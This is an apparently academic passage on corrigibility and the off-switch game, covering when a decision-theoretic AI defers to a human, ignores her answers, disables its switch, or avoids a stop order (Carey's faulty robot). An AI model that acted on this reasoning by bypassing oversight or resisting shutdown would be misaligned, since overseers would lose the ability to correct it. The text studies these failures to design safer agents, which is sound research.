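The argument also doesn't cover doubt about the objective, as Zhao acknowledges in a footnote. It requires the gambles in the series to be independent, but the true moral theory doesn't change from one gamble to the next. If a hundred archives have unrelated owners, deleting them all has about a 4 per cent chance of doing more harm than good, compared with 10 per cent for a single deletion. If one person owns them all, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Even with unrelated owners, the outcomes would be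 linked if the assistant were mistaken about what owners generally want. Zhao also excludes options that violate moral constraints, including constraints against imposing a risk of harm on people, and the assistant arguably imposes such a risk on the owner.

Another argument for risk neutrality is based on what the people affected would want. Zhao imagines ten hikers trapped by an avalanche and a rescuer who can either save four for certain or take an even chance of saving all ten. If nobody knows which four would be saved, each hiker has a 40 per cent chance of survival under the safe option and 50 per cent under the gamble. All ten would want the rescuer to gamble. But the archive's only owner bears all the risk, so her own attitude to risk ought to count.

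Whether an attitude to risk counts depends on what the agent takes the expected value of. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) distinguishes four versions of the expected value rule. In its example, two candidate values are equally probable and both risk-averse, so that an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth only 1 under each, instead of 2. The first option has a certain outcome worth 4 under one value and 0 under the other. The second gives an even chance of an outcome worth 4 under both values or one worth 0 under both. The standard version of the rule averages each option's worth under the two values, which gives 2 for the first option and 1 for the second. It therefore penalizes uncertainty about facts but not equally large uncertainty about value.

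The ex-post version averages over final outcomes and penalizes neither kind of doubt. The ex-ante version first combines all the uncertainty into one gamble over amounts of value, then asks how each candidate would rate that gamble. The reverse version penalizes only doubt about value. For the archive, suppose that under every candidate the owner gives the worst outcome of a gamble twice its actual probability and scales down the rest to match:

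| Version | Penalizes doubt about facts | Penalizes doubt about value | Score for deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | no | +2.6 |
| Ex-post | no | no | +2.6 |
| Ex-ante | yes | yes | −2.1 |
| Reverse | no | yes | −2.1 |

Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all versions agree on every set of options only if the agent is certain that a gamble should be valued by the expected value of its outcomes. This assumption is already in the first formula of the proof that averaging over objectives amounts to pursuing one. They don't say which version is right, but Sophie's chicken dinner can be used as a test. If the kind of doubt shouldn't matter, the standard and reverse versions are both wrong for a risk-averse person, because they treat the two kinds of doubt differently.

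That leaves the ex-post and ex-ante versions. *Moral Uncertainty* tentatively takes a position close to the ex-post version. It treats attitudes to uncertainty as a matter of rationality, not morality, and averages over outcomes even when a moral theory recommends something else. But it leaves open whether rationality permits giving extra weight to bad outcomes. The ex-ante version seems better suited to an assistant. If the owner would refuse to gamble with her records under every candidate, an assistant that gambles with them isn't doing what she wants. The case is less clear when the candidates differ in their attitudes to risk, which Dietrich and Jabarian set aside.

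Maximin judges each option by its worst possible value instead of its average. It keeps the archive, because deleting it could be worth −40 and keeping it is worth 0. But maximin ignores probabilities, so a single objection with a one-in-a-million chance of being right can rule out an act even when the stakes are not enormous. It can also be reckless. If keeping the archive had a one-in-a-million chance of being worth −41, maximin would delete it and accept a one-in-ten chance of −40.

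### What expected value lacks

Expected value leads to caution only if something is added. One option is a scale on which the possible harm is large enough, but the agent would need evidence for that scale. Another is to give bad outcomes extra weight, both when the agent doubts its objective and when it doubts the facts. Treating the worst case as about 1.6 times as probable as it is would be enough to save the archive. If the harm had a probability of one in a thousand, with the same values and the other two candidates in the same proportion, the factor would have to be about 155. A fixed weight therefore only moves the point at which the agent becomes bold. Risk-averse agents can also refuse free information, which is a further defect.

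A constraint against risking serious harm to someone without her consent would protect the archive however unlikely the harm, but it would need limits because almost every act puts somebody at some risk. Of these additions, only the consent requirement would itself lead the assistant to ask the owner. A larger scale or a risk-averse rule can make it keep the archive, but neither rewards it for finding out what she wants.

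## The off-switch game, where uncertainty does lead to deference

An expected-value maximizer can have a reason to ask even without a consent rule or extra weight on bad outcomes, as long as the answer gives it information about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for a game with one human, one robot and one decision. Alan Turing had suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep a thinking machine subordinate by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A capable machine might disable its switch first, so the researchers asked when it would prefer to leave the switch alone.

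### The moves and the payoffs

The robot is considering an act whose value to the human is $U$. She can tell whether the act would be good for her, but she can't write down her preferences correctly in advance, so the robot has only a probability distribution over $U$. By design, the robot's payoff is the same as hers. It moves first and has three options:

- *act*: the robot performs the act without giving her a say, for instance by disabling the off switch. The payoff is $U$.
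- *ask*: the robot tells her what it wants to do and waits. If she lets it go ahead, the payoff is $U$. If she switches it off, the payoff is 0.
- *switch itself off*: the payoff is 0.

Asking here means deferring, because the robot does whatever she decides. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows an act worth $U$. The robot's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\,0)$$

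The first term is the expected value if she decides. The second is the value of the robot's better alternative, which is to act if $E[U]$ is positive and switch itself off if it is negative. The robot defers when Δ is positive.

The rules of the game meet two of the three conditions for deference, since the agent loses nothing by waiting and the act is still available when she answers. The third condition, that her answer is informative, depends on $\pi$.

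Suppose the human's decision did not depend on $U$, and the act went ahead with a fixed probability $p$. Asking would then be worth $p\,E[U]$, which lies between 0, the value of switching off, and $E[U]$, the value of acting without asking. Asking would therefore never be better than the better of those two options. So a robot that regards the human as a random part of its surroundings has a reason to disable the switch. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier proposed adjusting the robot's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

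### Theorem 1: a human who never errs

A rational human in this game allows the act if $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. The expected value of asking is therefore $E[\max(U, 0)]$, because stopping the act replaces a negative $U$ with 0.

By Theorem 1, Δ is never negative if the human is rational. If the robot also gives some probability to $U$ being positive and some to $U$ being negative, Δ is positive and asking is the robot's only optimal move.

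The proof compares asking with each alternative. Asking beats acting by the harm she prevents, and it beats switching off by the benefit she allows:

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,E[\max(-U,0)],\; E[\max(U,0)]\,\big\}$$

Neither quantity can be negative. The first is positive if harm is possible, and the second if benefit is possible. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so it holds even if the robot is almost certain that the act is good.

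In Russell's hotel example, when Rob's estimate is spread evenly from −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 and booking is worth 10. The difference, Δ, is 8, which is the 40 per cent chance that Alice would regret the booking times her average loss of 20 in those cases. When the estimate is spread evenly from −10 to 90, Δ is only 0.5, a 10 per cent chance of regret times an average loss of 5.

Now suppose the estimate runs from −60 to 40. Booking is worth −10 on average, so Rob would do nothing if it couldn't ask. Asking is worth 8, because there is a 40 per cent chance that Alice would want the hotel, and its average value would then be 20. Being able to ask therefore makes Rob book more often.

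For the archive assistant, asking the owner is worth 6.6 and deleting at once is worth 2.6, so Δ is 4. This is the 0.1 probability that she treasures the records times the loss of 40 from deleting them. Here the spread of the candidate objectives matters as well as their mean. In the other archive, deletion is worth +100, +20 or −634, and the mean is still 2.6, but asking is worth 66, so Δ is 63.4.

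If the possible loss in the first archive grows, Δ rises with it until the loss reaches 66, where the assistant would stop deleting without asking. Beyond that point Δ stays at 6.6, because the benefit of asking is now the deletions she approves, which the assistant would not otherwise make.

### Good's theorem on free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to the theorem on free information, best known from I. J. Good's proof. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can work out a horse's chance of winning from its jockey's name alone or from that and many other facts. Ayer asked why, if each probability is correct given its evidence, she should bet using the one based on more evidence. Good answered that she can expect to choose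 at least as well with more evidence. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched one in an unpublished note.

Good's agent has to choose one of several acts and can first make an observation. Let $g(k, j)$ be the part of act $j$'s expected value that comes from the cases in which the observation has result $k$. An agent that chooses at once must pick one act for all the results, and gets the left-hand side below. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, and gets the right-hand side:

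$$\max_j \sum_k g(k,j) \;\le\; \sum_k \max_j g(k,j)$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side takes the largest term for every $k$, and no single act can do better than that. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the observation shows. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state. That government does at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country, because it could choose the same regime everywhere.

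In the off-switch game, the robot's possible acts are going ahead and doing nothing, and the observation is the human's decision. If she is rational, the robot would choose the same act as she does once it learned her decision. It therefore loses nothing by committing to obey her, so Theorem 1 follows from Good's theorem. Neth points out that if the human is fallible, learning her decision and obeying it can have different values.

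Good's proof covers only free information, which for Ahmed and Salow means information that takes no money or time and no missed opportunities to get. The proof also assumes that gathering the information doesn't change the facts or the available options. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check that it is dry, so he can't use it later.

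The agent must also trust itself to learn correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to implant a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. Such a prisoner may do better not to observe anything. Finally, the agent must maximize expected value.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees a gain only in expectation. A bettor who follows a wrong tip may lose money she would otherwise have kept. Likewise, if the human can make mistakes, a robot that asks may do worse than if it had not asked.

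### Theorem 2: a human who sometimes errs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car is fairly sure that it should drive there safely, and the toddler could not judge whether something was wrong with its driving.

In the extreme case, the robot is certain of $U$ and never has a reason to prefer asking. If it knows that the act is worth 10, asking is worth 10 times the probability that she allows it. If she wrongly stops one such act in a hundred, asking is worth 9.9, so the robot acts without asking. Δ is 0 only if she never errs, and even then the robot is indifferent between asking and acting.

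For intermediate cases, the researchers use a noisily rational human, who usually chooses what is better for her but errs more often when little is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

The parameter β measures how much she errs, in the same units as $U$. At β = 5 she allows an act worth −1 about 45 per cent of the time, but an act worth −10 only about 12 per cent of the time. As β approaches 0, she stops making mistakes, and as it grows without limit, her answer approaches a coin toss.

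Theorem 2 assumes that the robot's belief about $U$ is Gaussian, that is, a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, the rate at which the probability that she allows an act rises with the act's value. $C$ is the event that she corrects the robot, by stopping an act it would have performed or by allowing one it would have given up.

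The proof uses a standard identity for Gaussian variables, $E[U f(U)] = \mu E[f(U)] + \sigma^2 E[f'(U)]$. Substituting $\pi$ for $f$ gives the value of asking. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, so one subtracts μ, which leaves $\sigma^2 E[\pi'] - \mu(1 - E[\pi])$, and $1 - E[\pi]$ is the probability that she stops it. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, and the correction is that she lets the act go ahead. (The published proof sketch swaps the two cases, but its final formula is right.)

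The subtracted term is the value her corrections would lose if they were random. The term with σ² is the value gained because they are not random. The table shows both terms for a robot with μ = σ = 10, which assigns a 16 per cent probability to its act being harmful.

| β | Chance that she allows an act worth −10 | Gain from her judgment | Loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
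| 0 | 0% | 2.42 | 1.59 | +0.83 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.41 | 1.73 | +0.68 |
| 5 | 12% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 27% | 1.78 | 3.03 | −1.25 |
| no limit (coin toss) | 50% | 0 | 5.00 | −5.00 |

As β rises to 5, the gain from her judgment changes little, but she stops more and more acts that would have benefited her. At β = 10 she still stops most of the very harmful acts, but the robot expects to do better by acting alone.

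### The largest error the robot will tolerate

In the table, Δ reaches 0 at exactly β = 5. This follows from a formula found by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, who needed it to study whether agents that would each defer alone still do so in a group, which they often don't. With a Gaussian belief and a noisily rational human, the robot defers if and only if

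$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With μ = σ = 10, the condition is that β is at most 100/20 = 5.

To derive it, take a positive μ. The robot's alternative is to act, so Δ is minus the expected value of the acts she would stop:

$$\Delta = -E\big[U\,(1-\pi(U))\big]$$

Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the acts she would stop are harmful on average. The probability that she stops an act worth $x$ can be written as

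$$1-\pi(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{x/\beta}} = \frac{e^{-x/2\beta}}{e^{x/2\beta}+e^{-x/2\beta}}$$

Multiplying a Gaussian density by the factor $e^{-x/2\beta}$ gives another Gaussian density, times a positive constant $K$. The spread is still σ, but the mean moves from μ to $m = \mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. If $\varphi_{m,\sigma}$ is the new density, then

$$\Delta = -K\int \frac{x}{e^{x/2\beta}+e^{-x/2\beta}}\;\varphi_{m,\sigma}(x)\,dx$$

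The fraction in the integral takes equal and opposite values at $x$ and $-x$. If $m$ is 0, the density is symmetric around 0, the two halves cancel, and Δ is 0. If $m$ is positive, more of the density lies on the positive side, so the integral is positive and Δ is negative. If $m$ is negative, Δ is positive. So the robot defers exactly when μ is at most σ²/2β.

A refusal is evidence against the act, and σ²/2β measures how strong that evidence is. If the evidence lowers the robot's estimate of the act's value to 0 or below, the robot is willing to be bound by her refusal. Otherwise, the robot would still want to act after she refuses.

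Agrawal and colleagues prove that reversing the sign of every value in the robot's belief leaves Δ unchanged, because a noisily rational human is as likely to allow an act worth $x$ as to stop one worth $-x$. A robot with μ = −10 and σ = 10 therefore also stops asking once β exceeds 5, but it then switches itself off. It would look cautious to an observer, but it has stopped consulting the human for the same reason as the robot that acts alone. When the human never errs, however, the robot has no incentive to switch itself off (Theorem 1).

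The spread matters more than the mean because the formula squares it. If σ falls from 10 to 5 while μ stays at 10, the largest tolerable β drops from 5 to 1.25. So as the robot learns about its objective from other evidence, it accepts less error from the person overseeing it, and once it expects to learn nothing more, it has no reason to ask.

Few real beliefs are exactly Gaussian, but in the archive example this makes little difference. The three candidate objectives have a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 14.6, for which the formula gives a largest tolerable β of about 41. Calculating directly with the three candidates gives about 40. At that β, the owner would allow the deletion of records she treasures 27 per cent of the time and refuse 44 per cent of the deletions that are worth 10 to her. The assistant would still be willing to defer to her, because it only narrowly favors deletion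 and the possible harm is large.

### Why a designer cannot simply add uncertainty

Since the threshold grows with σ², a designer might try to get deference by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this in a version of the game where a designer builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how $U$ varies across customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy hint about her own $U$. The designer could program the robot to treat the hint as noisier than it is, which would leave the robot more uncertain about her $U$.

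A wider spread strengthened the robot's incentive to defer. But the robot produced the most value on average when its spread matched the one a correct reading of the hint would give, and it produced less as the spread grew beyond that.

One reason for the loss is that the robot defers when it shouldn't. For the robot with μ = σ = 10 and a human with β = 10, asking leaves the human worse off by 1.25 on average, because she mistakenly stops too many acts that would have benefited her. The robot should therefore act. But if the designer sets σ to 20 instead, the threshold σ²/2β rises from 5 to 20, so the robot asks and the human takes that loss.

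The robot also becomes worse at deciding what to propose, and this loss grows with the number of options. Suppose exactly one of several hotels would suit Alice. It is worth 30 to her, the others are worth −20, and she has dropped a hint that points to the right one 80 per cent of the time. Alice never errs, so she refuses any hotel that doesn't suit her. If Rob gives the hint its proper weight, it proposes the hotel the hint points to, and the expected value is 0.8 × 30 = 24. If Rob is programmed to treat the hint as noise, it proposes a hotel at random, and the expected value is 15 with two hotels and 3 with ten.

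Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in their own model. When the robot had more actions to choose from, it lost more value for a given increase in its incentive to defer. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so designers should represent the agent's uncertainty accurately.

That advice depends on the designer knowing how uncertain the robot should be. In the customer example, she knows how preferences vary and how noisy the hints are, but Russell wanted uncertain machines because people are bad at specifying such things. A robot that asks needlessly loses the benefits of acts that the human wrongly stops, while an overconfident robot carries out harmful acts that the human would have stopped. A designer who doubts her own estimates therefore has some reason to make the robot slightly more uncertain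 than those estimates imply, particularly where the possible harm is large and the robot has few options.

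## When the human's answer tells the agent too little

A noisily rational human errs mostly when little is at stake, but other errors have nothing to do with the stakes. Suppose the archive's owner always decides correctly, but the channel that carries her answer turns yes into no, or no into yes, with probability ε. The assistant asks and does what it hears. The deletions that would benefit her contribute 6.6 to the expected value and now go ahead with probability 1 − ε. The harmful deletion contributes −4 and slips through with probability ε. Asking is therefore worth

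$$6.6\,(1-\varepsilon) - 4\,\varepsilon = 6.6 - 10.6\,\varepsilon$$

Deleting at once is worth 2.6, so the assistant asks only if ε is below 4/10.6, or about 38 per cent. Above that rate, deleting would still have the higher expected value after a no.

### How much error the agent tolerates

For any act that the agent would otherwise perform, the largest tolerable error rate in the human's answers is L/(G + L), where G is the amount the beneficial cases add to the act's expected value and L is the amount the harmful cases subtract from it.

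| Case | G | L | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 6.6 | 4 | 38% |
| Hotel, value from −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Archive, treasured with probability 0.01 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Hotel, value from −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

The last row is Neth's example. Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel, and if more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers mislead it, Rob does better to book without asking. The threshold is so low because Rob has little to gain from asking. It falls towards zero as Rob becomes more confident, so at any error rate above zero, Rob will stop asking once it is confident enough.

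Engineers may be able to repair a bad communication channel, but Neth points out that people also lie about what they want, deceive themselves, and mislead others for strategic reasons. Programming the agent to take every answer at face value wouldn't solve this, because an agent with such a poor model of people would do badly at tasks that depend on understanding them.

Good's theorem on free information still holds in this example, because it concerns an agent that hears the answer and then chooses freely, whereas a deferring agent gives up the option of overruling the human. With a 2 per cent error rate, deferring is worth about 39.7 to Rob and booking at once is worth 40. Hearing the answer and staying free to ignore it is also worth 40, because after a no Rob still sees a 16 per cent chance that Alice wants the hotel, and booking it is worth 2.8 on average. Rob would therefore book even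 if Alice refused, which leaves her no better protected than if Rob had never asked.

One of Neth's referees objected that an agent shouldn't defer to unreliable answers. Neth agrees that Rob acts rationally and that its choice looks fine to an outsider if its probabilities are reasonable. But the right probabilities over objectives are presumably as hard to write down as the right objective. If designers set the probability that the owner treasures her records at 0.01 when 0.1 is correct, the tolerable error falls from 38 to 5 per cent (third row of the table). With one answer in ten garbled, the assistant would then delete without asking, although on the correct figures asking is worth 5.5 and deleting 2.6.

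Neth doesn't estimate how often agents would fail to defer, but argues that a single failure can be catastrophic if the act is irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common to ignore. The table supports the narrower conclusion that a little noise is enough to stop a confident agent from asking, including one that is confident by mistake, though even moderate noise does little to stop a doubtful one.

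### Agents that refuse free information

Neth describes three kinds of agent that fall outside Good's theorem and may rationally turn down information that costs nothing.

Risk-averse agents are the most awkward case, since a risk-averse rule is an obvious remedy for boldness. Suppose deleting an archive is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The assistant uses a rule like the philosopher Lara Buchak's, which starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Deleting at once scores −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2.

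Now the assistant can read a free report of the owner's wishes, which is wrong one time in five, and then decide for itself whether to delete the archive. If the report is that she objects, the probability that deletion is good falls to 69 per cent. Deletion then scores about −0.4, so the assistant keeps the archive. If the report is favorable, it deletes. Before reading, it therefore has a 0.02 probability of losing 10, a 0.72 probability of gaining 10, and a 0.26 probability of getting nothing. This plan scores −10 + 0.98² × 10 + 0.72² × 10 = 4.8. Deleting immediately scores 6.2, so the assistant deletes the archive without reading the report.

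The assistant avoids reading the report because it might be misled. It knows that a false objection would make it abandon the plan it now prefers and give up a good deletion. An expected-value maximizer would delete whatever the report said, so it would lose nothing by reading it.

The second kind of agent has a range of probabilities and judges each act by the least favorable one. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the owner of an archive wants it deleted. Deletion is worth +10 if she does and −5 if she doesn't, so its expected value is 2.5. A colleague offers to tell the assistant whether the owner and her business partner want the same thing. The assistant puts the probability that the partner wants deletion anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, whatever the owner wants. If it learns that the two agree, its probability that the owner wants deletion widens from 50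 per cent to the same range. At the least favorable figure, deletion is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. Learning that they disagree has the same effect. The assistant now values deletion at 2.5 but would decide against it after either answer, so it prefers not to know.

The third kind of agent doubts its own reasoning. Revising probabilities exactly is computationally intractable in general, and any physical system can malfunction, so Neth expects an advanced agent to allow for its own mistakes. If Rob thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it will draw the opposite conclusion from Alice's clear answer, the arithmetic is the same as for a noisy channel. But in this case even listening is worth less than booking, because Rob would act on its mistaken belief.

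Neth answers the possible objection that nobody should build agents like these by arguing that many people dislike risk and ambiguity and may want assistants that share their attitude. Anyone who hopes to prove that a machine will be beneficial therefore faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions about how the machine reasons lead to strong theorems that may apply to few real machines, but little can be proved from weaker assumptions that cover more of them.

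### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, and her own preferences as well. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side private information and found that an assistant can have reason to act alone even when the human never errs and the two share a payoff.

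In their File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

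| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth +2 on average, so she allows it. Since each version is equally likely, always waiting is worth 1 on average.

The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code at once and wait only when it has modern code. When it waits, the human again allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Running legacy code without waiting adds the +3 from the case where she would have blocked harmless code, and it loses nothing, because she would have approved the code with payoff −1 anyway.

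It seems that a better-informed human should get more deference, and often she does. If she knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait without losing anything. But Garber and colleagues also give a game with three equally likely versions in which telling her more has the opposite effect. Code A works on versions 1.0 and 2.0, and code B on versions 1.1 and 2.0:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
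|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first she sees only whether her version begins with 1 or 2. The assistant does best to wait for her decision on both kinds of code. She allows them on version 2.0 and stops them otherwise, which earns 6/6 = 1. If the assistant ran code A without waiting, it would also run it on versions 1.0 and 1.1, adding +1 and −2, so it would earn only 5/6.

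Then she learns her full version number. If the assistant still waits with both kinds of code, she stops them on 1.0 and allows them on 1.1, where they are worth a total of +1. That earns 7/6. But because she now approves code A on version 1.1, they incur the −2 that had made it unwise to run code A without asking, even if the assistant waits. Running code A without asking now only adds the gain of 1 from running it on version 1.0. The assistant therefore runs code A at once and waits only with code B, which earns 4/3. She is better off, but the assistant defers to her less.

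Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less often. Garber and colleagues interpret waiting partly as a message. In the first game, the human can tell from being asked that the code is modern. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) contains a related case where the assistant asks only when it has seen a bad state, so the human infers from the question that the state is bad and switches the assistant off.

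Communication can help, but it doesn't always make the assistant more likely to wait. If the assistant in the File Deletion Game could tell the human which code it has and then wait, she would run the code only when it worked, and the pair would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average. If she could instead tell the assistant her version number, it could act alone and also earn 2. So waiting is optimal when the assistant can communicate everything it knows, but unnecessary when the human can. The effect of partial communication is hard to predict. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the assistant send one more kind of message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

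None of this behavior hurts the human as measured by the payoff the model gives her. Garber and colleagues worry that this payoff may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case an agent that bypasses her to increase it may do harm. They also assume that her answers are free, that she is rational, and that the game lasts one round, and they leave open how often such examples arise in practice. They show that neither informing people nor keeping the agent ignorant reliably makes the agent defer.

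### When the agent's model of the objective is wrong

In all these cases, the agent's description of what might be at stake is correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when that description contains a programming error. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the original name for assistance games.

A human recommends one of two acts to a robot, which then decides for itself. The safe act is worth 1 to her. The risky act is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. Only she knows θ. The robot understands the formula correctly with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it has a sign error and believes the risky act is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

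The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and learns from the human's recommendation, but it prefers the risky act under both values of θ, so nothing she says can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ = 1, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to her expected return. She can't earn more than 2 in any other case, so her expected return is negative whatever she does.

Carey then adds a stop order. After choosing the risky act, the robot passes through a state where she can tell it to shut down before the act takes effect. If the robot weighs this order like any other evidence, a faulty robot still ignores it, because it thinks going on is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0. No policy then gives her a positive return. But if the engineers hard-code the robot to obey the stop order, she can recommend the safe act and give the stop order to any robot that disregards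 this advice. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, so her expected return is 0.9.

This remedy fails if the robot can avoid the state where she can stop it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward equals what the robot expects from continuing, the robot leaves the button alone when avoiding it brings a slight loss, but avoids it when there is a slight gain, perhaps from using the button's parts for something else.

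A defender can reply that the robot should have been uncertain about the sign too. Carey answers that it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Engineers would have to use approximations, any of which could contain bugs, and an off switch is meant to work when other safeguards have failed. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the rest of the system and that the system has no incentive to remove.

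The 10 per cent error rate is an assumption, and Carey chose the payoffs so that the error would cause a large loss. But the result doesn't depend on those numbers. If an error makes one act look best under every candidate objective, the human's answer is useless to the agent, however clear and correct it is.

### Acts that suit two goals

An answer can also be too weak to overcome what the agent already believes. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a robot that infers a person's goal from her actions. The robot and the person are building a shape out of blocks and have already stacked one block on another. The person will add a block, and then the robot will add one. She wants either shape 1, which needs two more blocks at the side, or shape 2, which needs one at the side and one on top.

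The robot assumes that she acts as she would if she were working alone. Under shape 1, she must put her block at the side. Under shape 2, either position is equally good, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. If it initially gives shape 1 a probability of $b$ and she puts her block at the side, its new probability is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This probability is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. If $b$ is 0.25, for example, the new probability is 0.4, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes shape 2. If she puts her block on top instead, she rules out shape 1 herself. So when the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of shape 2, a person who wants shape 1 can't get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit the inference ceiling. It remains no matter how rational the robot assumes she is, because her best act under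 one goal is also a best act under the other.

Their solution is a robot that treats her acts as deliberate signals. If she wants shape 2 and knows the robot is watching, she has a reason to put her block on top, because that leaves no doubt. If the robot expects her to reason this way, it will conclude from a block at the side that she wants shape 1. She can then correct the robot whatever it believed before, and she loses nothing by signaling because both positions serve shape 2 equally well.

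Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this is optimal for games in which the person is almost perfectly rational, every goal has its own signal, and signaling never leaves the person worse off. Other researchers have objected that how well such a robot does depends on whether people mean their acts as signals. Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and the person isn't signaling. The ordinary robot always builds shape 2 and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The robot that looks for signals is wrong whenever someone who wants shape 2 happens to put her block at the side, which is 40 per cent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot that looks for signals still gives people more control over the outcome. It does, but only people who know the convention can make full use of that control.

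### Ranking deference above the task

Defenders of uncertain agents can accept all these counterexamples. The original theorems give conditions under which an agent does better by deferring, and designers can try to meet them by giving agents accurate probabilities, realistic models of human error and better ways to exchange information. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find that an agent dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. That supports Russell's starting point, but it doesn't show that uncertainty is enough to make the agent defer.

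*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted. If the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. An assistant that can read the owner's letters about her records may have nothing left to ask her. The human's answer therefore has to tell the agent something it can't find out more easily elsewhere.

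Other proposals try to make deference independent of information. *The Veto Variable* cites the researcher Paul Christiano's idea that training which rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown may produce a stable disposition to accept correction. Nayebi instead gives the agent five goals in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of its scores on these goals, and the weights must satisfy several inequalities. The one that secures deference is

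$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\,\alpha_4 + B\,\alpha_5$$

The weights $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_3$, $\alpha_4$ and $\alpha_5$ belong to deference, truthfulness, low impact and the task, and $B$ is the largest gain or loss possible in the task. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference score from −1 to +1, which adds $2\alpha_1$ to the sum. Waiting can lower the rest of the sum by at most $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$, which is less than $2\alpha_1$, so waiting always gives the higher sum.

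For the archive assistant, $B$ is 40. Let the weights be 250, 200, 150, 100 and 1 in order of priority. Waiting adds 500 and subtracts at most 480, so the assistant asks the owner regardless of what it believes about her wishes or how often the channel garbles her answer. Nayebi points out that this also avoids the effects Garber and colleagues found, because the proof doesn't depend on who knows what.

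This guarantee can lead to worse results. If the owner's answer is a coin toss, asking is worth 1.3 and deleting at once is worth 2.6, but the assistant still asks. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant always waits. The pair then earns 1 instead of 7/4 if the assistant doesn't tell the owner which code it has, and 2 if it does, so the task score gives it a reason to tell her.

Nayebi's proof that the human benefits also assumes Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution, so it doesn't cover a person who fails to stop the agent when she should. The ranking ensures that the agent asks, but whether asking helps still depends on how well she answers.

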